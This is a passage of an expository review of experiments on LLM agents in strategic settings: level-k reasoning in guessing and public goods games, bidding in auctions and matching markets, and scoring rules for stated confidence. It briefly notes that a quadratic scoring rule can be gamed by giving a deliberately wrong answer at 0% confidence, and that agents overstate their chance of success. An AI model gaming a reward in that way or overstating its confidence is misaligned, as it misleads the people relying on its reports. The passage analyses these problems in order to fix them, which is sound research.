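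They then stopped specifying the opponent's level and said only who the opponent was. The table shows the level each model played most often in the guessing game. "Equilibrium" means the model went straight to the end of the reasoning, where everyone picks 0.

| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
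| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| o3-mini | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Two steps of reasoning was about the right depth against Nagel's students, so five of the eight models judged people fairly well, and not all language models overrate humans. It is also hard to call the level a limit on a model's ability, since the table shows the same model playing level 2 against a person and reasoning all the way to the equilibrium against a copy of itself. When level-k is applied to people, a level-2 player is usually taken to be someone who can't or won't think further. Here the level mostly reflects what the model expects of its opponent.

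Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli write that they focus on two-player games. If these include the guessing game, stopping at level 2 shows what a model expected but isn't good play. With two players, the target is below the average of the two numbers, so the lower number always wins and 0 is a dominant strategy.

Models seem to miss that 0 is dominant in the two-player game. Alekseenko and colleagues included two-player games, and the models did not identify 0 as dominant in any of their 500 explanations. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) disguised the game so that models would be less likely to recognise it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3.5 models averaged between 11 and 30, and none ever chose 0. In the human experiment that the study copied, about 10% of students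 and 36% of professionals chose 0. These models are all old, but the type of error matters because level-k does not explain it very well. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponents choose, so a player who overlooks it has not made a mistake about their level of reasoning.

### A level that stays put

An agent with a false picture of its rivals could correct it by watching them play. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether agents do this, using the Qwen 2.5 family of open models. The experiment covered all 360 combinations of six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five temperatures, two degrees of numerical compression, three wordings of the task, and versions with and without instruction training. In each combination, 24 groups of four agents played a public goods game.

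In this game, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group gains 1.6 from a token that costs its owner 1. A player who cares only about money keeps everything. In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds.

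Contributions rose slightly rather than fell, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. They declined in a few combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model and competitive wording, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round. The models also did not defect at the end. When the prompt said that this was the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. It did respond to the type of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level that suits the category of game and then holds it, without revising its beliefs or working backwards from the last round.

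The flat contributions are weaker evidence for this than they look. All four members of a group ran on the same model with the same settings. If they all start at about the same amount and each roughly matches what the others give, no agent sees anything that would prompt it to change its contribution. A mixed group with one persistent free-rider would better test whether agents revise their beliefs. The last-round result doesn't have this problem, because a player who cares about money should keep everything in the final round whatever the others do.

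Teo also reports that the level rises with model size, but the two games give different results. In the guessing game, larger models guessed lower from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, except for the 3-billion model, whose average jumped from 0.9 to 44.5 when Teo compressed it less. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That guess is about level 0.3 if reasoning starts at 50, but level 2 if it starts at 100, because 44.44 is 100 × (2/3)², the limit a player reaches by ruling out impossible targets twice.

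In the public goods game, Teo told agents what the others would contribute and measured how closely the agents followed. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. People who cooperate conditionally add 0.5 to 0.7. The larger models clearly followed more closely, but this seems closer to a measure of reciprocity than of depth of reasoning, because a player who wanted only money and reasoned a single step would contribute nothing, however generous the others were.

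Teo's results on variety are more useful to a designer. Human guesses cluster around several levels because people differ. Raising a model's temperature only spread its choices more widely around a single level, much as noise would. Pooling agents with different settings came closer to human variety, increasing the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. So even if level-k describes each agent, a market full of copies may contain just one level rather than the mixture of level-1 and level-2 players familiar from theory.

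Letting players pay to fine one another, a standard remedy, also failed in these games. It raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but the models' final contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Three of the six model sizes tended to fine the most generous members, though Teo warns that this finding was unstable.

The Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024 and do not reason at length before they answer, so newer models may behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did switch to defecting in the last round. Teo also cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods than other models did. The claim that levels stay fixed does not hold generally either. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that agents in a repeated guessing game started at level 0 to 1,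 below human players, but moved towards equilibrium as people do.

### Games designed to reveal the level

In many games, researchers cannot tell a player's level from their choices. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide ten items, and a level-0 player claims three. A level-1 player claims the other seven. A level-2 player expects a claim of seven and so claims three, the same as the level-0 player.

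Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which almost every level up to 10 leads to a different choice. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly two less than the other player or 8 for asking one less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another, five players sit in a ring, and the choices from level 0 upwards are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. The upward jumps prevent a model from getting the answer by subtracting the same number each time.

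When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro found the exact best response in 71% to 92.5% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but came within one level in at least 91%. Its reasoning steps were correct, but it took one too few. This error began when the opponent was above level 4, which is also where the descriptions switched from plain language to a numbered level. Sonnet may have taken "level 7" as the level to play instead of the level to beat, a misreading of the instructions that would have nothing to do with how far it can reason.

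Accuracy seemed to collapse when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices, never exceeding 2.5% in a bargaining game. Much of the collapse probably comes from the scoring. Each player in the game demands 1 to 20. If the demands total more than 20, the lower one earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. Level 0 demands 20 and level 1 demands 19, so the scoring treats 18 as the only right answer to a level-1 opponent. But Zhang and Sarkar generated the past choices with a noisy logit formula, under which this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands 18, 17 or 16. Against such an opponent, a demand of 18 earns 5.9 on average and a demand of 15 earns 10.5, so the scoring would have marked a model wrong for responding well to the evidence.

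The same problem affects the game with amounts from 50 to 70. Against the deepest opponent, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, but the scoring required 50. The opponent chose 52 about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 would have earned about 68 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70.

### Reasoning or recall

The guessing game has appeared in textbooks and newspapers for decades, so a low guess could come from memory. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that support this possibility. In one, models did much worse on games with random payoffs than on well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the famous answer after a change in the payoffs made it wrong.

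A fitted level also does not always match the reasoning that a model writes down. Trencsenyi and colleagues counted the steps in the models' explanations and found a little over two for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o's guesses implied 3.7 steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's implied 1.9.

Recall can't be the whole explanation, however. The models in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment made the right choice at most levels of a previously unpublished ring game, and their stated expectations agreed closely with their choices when they knew the opponent's level. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's models also handled the unlabelled payoff table. Recent models evidently can carry out level-k reasoning, but it is still unclear how many steps they will choose to take when nobody tells them. Recall of how people play, or of the textbook answer, may well influence that choice.

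### Whether a level carries over to another game

To rely on level-k, a designer would have to measure an agent's level in one setting and use it in another. Liu and colleagues report that a model's fitted level changed little from one opponent to the next across their 15 games. But levels could change a good deal when a model saw a record of past rounds or talked with an adviser. With no extra help, the average levels ran from 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.13 for Llama 3.1 70B. A record of past rounds raised DeepSeek-V3 to 1.46, and a short conversation with an adviser running on the same model lowered GPT-4o mini from 0.74 to 0.30. The models' ranking also depended on the formula, since Llama came first under level-k but scored 0.75 under the cognitive hierarchy model, well behind GPT-4o at 1.25.

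AI models can also play at lower levels than people. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran a tournament of the Colonel Blotto game, in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states and tries to win more states than the opponent. An almost equal split counts as level 0, and each further level gives up one more state to strengthen the others. Humans and AI models each submitted 207 entries. Level 0 accounted for 27.1% of the AI entries and 6.8% of the human ones. Nearly half of the human entries were at level 4, the most successful level, and all of the top ten entries were human.

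Some of the AI entries came from very small models, which lowers the AI average. The average entry scored 206.5 out of 413, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's entries averaged 294 and GPT-5's 277. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 178, and the best human entry scored 357. Evidently, models can appear to reason less deeply than people when allocating resources, even if they appear to reason more deeply when guessing numbers.

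Changes in reasoning depth are a problem for mechanisms that depend on knowing the agents' levels. Kneeland's trading mechanism, for instance, pays level-1 and level-2 traders according to beliefs that the designer has to know in advance. A designer who took those levels from human experiments could be wrong once the agents learned that they were trading with other AI models, since most models then reasoned further or went straight to equilibrium. Correcting the agents' beliefs directly, by showing them how participants have played, would probably be more practical.

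## Experiments in auctions and matching: do AI agents follow dominant strategies?

A player in a guessing game has to predict the others, so a bad guess may only mean that it misjudged them. In a second-price auction, an agent does best by bidding its true value whatever its rivals do, so a wrong bid must come from a mistake about the rules, a slip or a bad habit. The experimenters also tell each agent what the item is worth to it. Their experiments therefore show whether agents that know their values bid them, but they cannot reproduce the mistake of B's agent, which misread a contract and bid 45 for a licence worth 25.

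### Sealed bids and rising prices

Zhu and colleagues gave three bidders, all running on older models, values drawn at random from $0 to $49. In one format, the agents submitted sealed bids under second-price rules. In the other, a clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and at each price the agents chose whether to stay in, without learning when their rivals left. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

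| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models underbid on average, and the clock auction brought their bids closer to their true values. A clock auction ends before the winner has to leave, so the clearest evidence comes from the losing bidders, who left within $0.33 to $1.16 of their value on average. Some of the remaining gap is due to the size of the price steps, as with one agent that had a value of $34 and planned to leave at $33.50.

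Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to bid above its value about a quarter of the time and below it about half the time. These errors partly cancelled out, so the average shortfall was only 50 cents even though its bids typically missed its value by $2. Across the four models, sealed bids were too high or too low by an average of $3.20.

Small bidding errors reduce profit only slightly. Against two honest rivals, an agent that values the item at $40 but bids $39 gives up less than 2 cents on average, because the lower bid changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $39 and $40. But an agent that bids half its value gives up half its expected profit.

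### A correct proof for the wrong auction

More capable models hardly make these mistakes. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report sealed bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the rules, these bids differed from the honest bid by only 3 cents on average. Many of the models' plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding is dominant, which the older models almost never wrote.

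But rewording the auction's description misled two of the models. In the new description, each bidder faces a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else. The auction is the same, but the phrase "second-highest bid" no longer appears. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value before, now missed it by an average of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average miss rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values.

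Nearly all of Sonnet 5's error came from 145 plans in which it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where each of three bidders offers two thirds of its value, but the auction it faced was not first-price. Of all the errors in these experiments, this is the closest to a confident error, because the agent misread the rules and then followed its misreading exactly.

If a bidder offers two thirds of its value while its two rivals bid their true values, it loses about a quarter of its expected profit. If all three make the same mistake, the one with the highest value still wins but pays a third less, and the seller bears the whole loss.

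Wording also affected Sonnet 5 in the clock auction, where its exit prices were off by an average of $0.49 with one description and $2.12 with another. Neither error is large, but an auctioneer who tests only one description could easily miss the difference.

### Errors with a direction

Random noise should produce errors on both sides of the value. A logit bidder with a value of $25, two honest rivals and a precision of 3 per dollar misses its value by about $3.40 on average, close to the older models' figure. It underbids slightly more often than it overbids, about 55% of the time, because overbidding costs a little more than underbidding by the same amount.

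The older models were far more lopsided. Gemini 2.0 Flash planned to bid below its value 88% of the time under the standard description, and when any of the four models planned to bid below its value, it did so 97% of the time. About 40% of the plans were exact copies of a plan that the same model had written for the same value and instructions.

People's errors also run mostly in one direction, but it is the opposite one. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with human bidders, whose bids they reconstructed from the summary statistics of published experiments. In second-price auctions, people mostly overbid. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B mostly underbid, GPT-5 mini bid its value, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid as people do. Haiku's small average shortfall in the other experiment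 suggests that this tendency is not very stable. A seller who used human data to predict revenue from the underbidding models would overestimate it.

Human data are a better guide to which formats are hard for AI agents. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash strayed further from the theoretical bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Where there were enough data, they also resembled people in straying less in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. Llama 3 8B made large errors in every format, and ranking the formats by the size of its errors gives roughly the reverse of the human order.

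A false belief about the rules can explain a bias in one direction, but it does not fully explain the older models' behavior. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o bid under first-price and third-price rules as well as second-price rules. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid under third-price rules is twice one's value. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average under all three rules. An agent that believed every auction was first-price, and responded well to that belief, would have bid two thirds of its value. GPT-4o's behavior looks more like a tendency to bid slightly below value under any rules.

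None of the models of error in this literature easily explains this. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), bids should change when the rules change the payoffs. In Berk-Nash equilibrium, a player may hold a false theory but must choose the best action under it. Level-k reasoning and cursed equilibrium do not apply to a second-price bidder that knows its own value.

Large errors also came from the agents' plans, not only from rare slips. Some bids were off by $10 to $20. About a third of the older models' sealed-bid plans had no rule for setting the bid relative to the value, and bids made under those plans fell short by $4.84 on average. One Gemini agent with a value of $17 reasoned that half its value was a good starting point and bid $8.50. Because that bid followed from the plan, a confirmation screen would not have caught the error.

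### What the clock changes

Obvious strategy-proofness correctly predicts that clocks help. It means that a bidder can see that honesty is safe without considering its rivals' bids case by case. Logit noise predicts the reverse if the precision stays the same, because a clock gives the bidder a new chance to make a mistake at every price. The logit bidder with a value of $25 and a precision of 3 would leave before the price reached $17 more than half the time, even if it expected to make no later mistakes. The older models dropped out at prices far closer to their values. An analyst could make the formula fit the results by raising the precision for clock auctions, but would then have to measure the precision separately for each format.

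Obvious strategy-proofness may not be the main reason that clock auctions work. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, proposes that people find a dominant strategy by comparing neighbouring options. For a firm that values a licence at 25, bids of 24 and 25 lead to different results only when the best rival bid lies between them, and in that case 25 wins at a profit. The same comparison favours 24 over 23, and so on, so a bidder who keeps moving to the better neighbour always arrives at the honest bid. In a clock auction, bidders face this comparison at every price, when they decide whether to leave now or stay one step longer.

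Zhang supports this with an earlier experiment on people. Some subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched it play out on a rising price clock. Because bidders still commit to a number in advance, this format is not obviously strategy-proof, but it closed about half of the gap in honesty between sealed bids and a full clock auction. Letting people decide as the price rose closed only another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Seeing when rivals left accounted for nearly all of the rest. Zhang acknowledges that people may instead have learned from the clock's feedback.

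Describing a sealed auction as a clock had mixed effects. Shah and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bids were already nearly honest. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it helped Gemma a lot and made Gemini much worse. Running an actual clock auction helped all four models. Rivals' exits cannot explain the gains in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because the agents did not see them. The clock auction also helped agents whose plans did not state the rule for leaving, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's exits missed by 43 cents in those cases, compared with 27 cents when its plan stated the rule.

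### When a wrong bid costs nothing

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends second-price rules to more complicated sales by charging each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. With a single item, this charge equals the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such a single-item auction 30 times with each of two models. The winning bidder valued the item at 90, and its rivals valued it at 65 and 40.

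Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether a strategy-proof mechanism produces honest bids depends on the model behind the agent. The item went to the right bidder in all 60 auctions, so a seller who checked only the allocation would not have noticed the difference.

The difference is real, but none of Llama 3.1's misreports cost it anything, because with honest rivals any bid above 65 wins and pays 65. A bid of 100 would have lost money only if a rival had bid between 90 and 100. The perfect allocation is therefore little evidence of how well the auction would work with closer rivals. Here too, a scoring program initially distorted the results. It took the first number in each reply as the bid, which made Llama 4 Scout look less honest until Albayaydh and Zhao corrected the program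 and repeated the test.

The models also bargained, a task with no dominant strategy. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. An even split of both goods yields 75% of the greatest possible joint value. In free conversation, completed deals averaged 75% of that maximum with Llama 3.1 and 76% with Llama 4 Scout. Requiring a message format raised Scout's average to 84% but hardly changed Llama 3.1's. The format alone is therefore not enough to make agents that split goods evenly out of habit look for a better trade.

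### Honest rankings under five matching rules

Matching rules assign people to places such as schools or jobs without using prices. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z. Bob's first choice is X, where he has priority over Ann. Cat's first choice is Y, where Ann has priority over her.

Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their favourite school first, and each school holds its best applicant so far but can drop them for a better one. Suppose Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z, and Cat's first choice is Y. X rejects Ann, she applies to Y, and Y drops Cat to take her. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final, so Y has already taken Cat when Ann applies, and Ann ends up at Z. She could have secured Y by falsely ranking it first, so the Boston mechanism, unlike deferred acceptance, is not strategy-proof for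 applicants.

Under deferred acceptance, an applicant may hold a place just long enough to push someone else out, and then lose it. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) finds such applications, removes them and runs the procedure again. Applicants often do better, but the rule is no longer strategy-proof.

Random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are both strategy-proof. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order from the places that are left. When top trading cycles is applied to schools, each applicant points to a favourite school and each school points to its highest-priority applicant. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, each applicant in it gets a place at the school they point to.

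*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested all five rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, whose reasoning setting was turned off. Five agents competed for five places, and each knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The human figures in the table come from earlier experiments, and only those for deferred acceptance and EADA were collected under closely matching conditions.

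| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Low |

The agents were more honest than people under both deferred acceptance and EADA. They were also more honest under deferred acceptance than under EADA, as theory predicts, whereas people in the matching experiment were more honest under EADA. That human result may not be reliable, because *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) tested parents as well as students and found frequent misreporting under both rules, with no significant difference in honesty.

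Top trading cycles is the exception to the theory. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under it than under EADA, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was less honest, even though lying can never benefit an agent under top trading cycles and sometimes can under EADA. An agent may fail to work out that honesty is its best strategy under a strategy-proof mechanism. Random serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five mechanisms, produced almost perfect honesty. Familiarity may also have helped, because some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy when the instructions had named neither.

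GPT-5.2 also misreported more when the instructions described job seekers and companies than when they described pupils and high schools, or parents and nurseries, although the preferences and rules were identical. In some of the job-market versions, top trading cycles produced an efficient result in fewer than half the trials. In the rest, some applicants could have done better without making others worse off. Quantal response and level-k models would predict the same play in all three settings, since the payoffs are the same.

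### One sentence helps, and more thinking can hurt

Changing the format of a market is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the instructions. For auctions, one short explanation included the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." For deferred acceptance with four students and four schools, they explained that rejections only redirect an applicant. Other prompts listed the possible outcomes, or asked the agents to plan ahead or think about their rivals. The table covers the four older models. Its matching errors are the share of school pairs that the agents put in the wrong order.

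| Added text | Average miss in auctions | Wrongly ordered pairs in matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Plan one step ahead | Not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan two steps ahead | Not tested | 5.1% |
| What will others do? | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| What do others expect of you? | $3.87 | 9.1% |

Telling agents why honesty is safe nearly eliminated ranking errors. Asking them to think harder about the game made play worse overall, especially for Gemma, whose ranking errors rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what others expected of it. Gemini's rankings hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts give an agent that has not recognised the dominant strategy more reasons to second-guess itself. That explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct errors by asking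 for more reasoning steps.

The auction results are less certain than they look in the table. Neither improvement was significant in the strictest test, which treats the four models as only four observations, and the harm from asking what others expect was not statistically clear in auctions either. But one prompt about rivals, which stated that all bidders were rational and knew this about each other, reduced the average miss from $3.16 to $2.13.

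The safety explanation improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43% but left the bids almost unchanged. A deployer should therefore judge such instructions by the agents' bids rather than their explanations.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the full ranking with a series of yes-or-no questions, a form of deferred acceptance that is obviously strategy-proof for the school priorities they used. The rankings reconstructed from the answers contained no errors, but they could miss mistakes, because a student who accepts the first school offered leaves no pairs to compare. The researchers therefore checked each decision and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 errors in 194 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and the other two models made none. In 13 of its errors, Claude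 turned down its favourite remaining school. The instructions may have encouraged this by saying that a refused school would stay available, when in fact another student could take it first.

### When the agent has to estimate the value

In one group of auctions, Shah and colleagues gave each agent only a private estimate of the item's value, which was the same for everyone. The winner's curse, in which the bidder with the most inflated estimate wins and overpays, was stronger under first-price rules than under second-price rules for all five models, as it is for people. This was true even of GPT-5 mini, which had bid almost perfectly when told what the item was worth to it. Cursed equilibrium is a natural explanation for this kind of error.

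Even in those auctions, the agents received their estimates as numbers. None of these experiments asked an agent to work out a value from a document, as B's agent had to. Better bidding doesn't protect an agent that misjudges the value. If Gemma had believed the licence was worth 45 and underbid by its usual $5.30, it would have bid 39.70, just below A's 40, and B would have lost nothing. GPT-5 would have bid the full 45, and B would have lost 15.

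## Paying agents to state how sure they are

If firm B's agent had been moderately unsure of its reading of the contract, it would have bid below A's 40, which would have saved B from the mistake. Bidders in an auction don't have to state how sure they are, but a designer can ask agents for this and pay them so that an honest answer is the most profitable one.

### The quadratic rule

Suppose that an agent answers a question and states a probability *q* that its answer is right. When the truth comes out, it receives

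*S* = 1 − (*q* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan, in *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms*, give this formula, the Brier score, as a common example of a proper scoring rule, which is a payment for forecasts under which stating one's true belief maximises one's expected reward. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average payment is

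1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

For a given answer, *q* affects only the last term, which disappears when *q* equals *p*.

An agent that always says it is 95% sure, and believes it, but is right 60% of the time earns 0.6375 per question on average. It would earn 0.76 by saying 60%, so its overconfidence costs it 0.35², or 0.1225. But judging by its own belief, the agent expects 0.9525 from saying 95% and 0.83 from saying 60%, so it thinks saying 60% would cost it 0.1225. Multiplying the payment by a thousand would not change its answer, because the rule rewards it for reporting what it believes, and it already does that.

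Rules that look similar can reward agents for exaggerating their confidence. One such rule pays 1 − |*q* − *x*|, where *q* is the agent's stated probability of being right and *x* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this rule, an agent that knows it is right 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average by saying 60% and 0.6 by saying 100%.

The quadratic rule also has a loophole when the agent chooses the answer as well as the confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns the full payment of 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by paying 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. An agent that states its true chance *p* of being right then earns *p*² on average, so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, which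 pays ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one when the stated confidence is *q*, is also proper, but adding the same bonus of 1 for a right answer does not close the loophole. An agent that honestly states a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

A good score takes more than calibration, which is agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. An agent that says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a constant forecast gives no information about which answers to trust. That agent scores 0.76, while one that says 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right at those rates, scores 0.85.

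### A fine for wrong answers

Many schemes let the agent decline to answer instead of having it state a probability. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *c*, and declining scores 0. An agent that believes it is right with probability *b* expects to score *b* − *c*(1 − *b*) by answering, so it answers when *b* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*).

The licence auction already works like this. If B outbids A, B gains 5 if the agent has read the contract correctly and loses 15 if it has not. The loss is three times the gain, so this amounts to a fine of 3.

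The table compares the overconfident agent with a well-calibrated one that is 90% sure.

| Fine *c* | Confidence needed to answer | Average result: 95% sure, right 60% of the time | Average result: 90% sure, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0, whether or not it answers |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 (declines) | 0 (declines) |

At *c* = 3 the overconfident agent expects to gain 0.8 per question but actually loses 0.6. Raising the fine increases its losses until *c* passes 19, when it stops answering. The calibrated agent, whose answers were worth having at *c* = 3, stops answering well before then.

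Developers have tended not to penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess then can't score worse than "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores are selecting for guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. (It prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for training and warns that the incentive doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

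### How sure agents are and how often they are right

Current models mostly don't estimate that chance accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 widely used models on reasoning tasks. They were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Agents that carry out long tasks seem to do worse. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested expected to succeed 2 to 3.5 times as often as they did. For work that failed, 62% of the predictions put the chance of success at 70% or higher. Asking before the work began did not solve the problem, since Gemini 3 Pro's estimates at that point averaged 99%, higher than its estimates afterwards.

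Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its tasks to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. But Kaddour and colleagues found that the estimate fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so a deployer who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped the wrong jobs. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, instead grew more overconfident as they worked through software tasks.

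One possible cause is that an agent reviewing its own work has an incentive to justify actions it has already committed to, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests. The paper concludes that agents' stated confidence can help to rank their attempts but needs correction before anyone treats it as a probability. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search, which returns noisy evidence, also systematically makes agents overconfident. An agent that works from documents, as B's does, may well have the same weakness.

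Self-questioning helps only a little. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 41% of a set of short factual questions wrong when it answered all of them. A procedure that made the model question itself first, with a cut-off of 0.90, let it answer 85% of the questions, and it got 35% of those wrong. Some of these errors may come from faults in the questions or the answer key, because the much weaker Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher on the same set.

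### Stating the fine in the prompt

A penalty for wrong answers could make a model more cautious, but it won't make the model accurate if the model can't judge its own chances of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

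The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. With a stated fine of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no fine and no mention of scoring, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a useful safeguard.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models such as Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 that they would be fined for wrong answers, with fines ranging from 0.1 to 100. On very hard exam questions, the models kept answering nearly everything, however large the fine. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Models also responded weakly to stakes in games. Kalai and colleagues may have seen more caution because their prompt stated the threshold, whereas a model told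 only the fine has to work out the threshold itself.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the fine. At fines of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models they list. GPT-5 nano's average loss, scaled for the size of the fine, fell from 0.69 to almost zero. But none of the ten reached a positive score, because their stated confidence was still too high.

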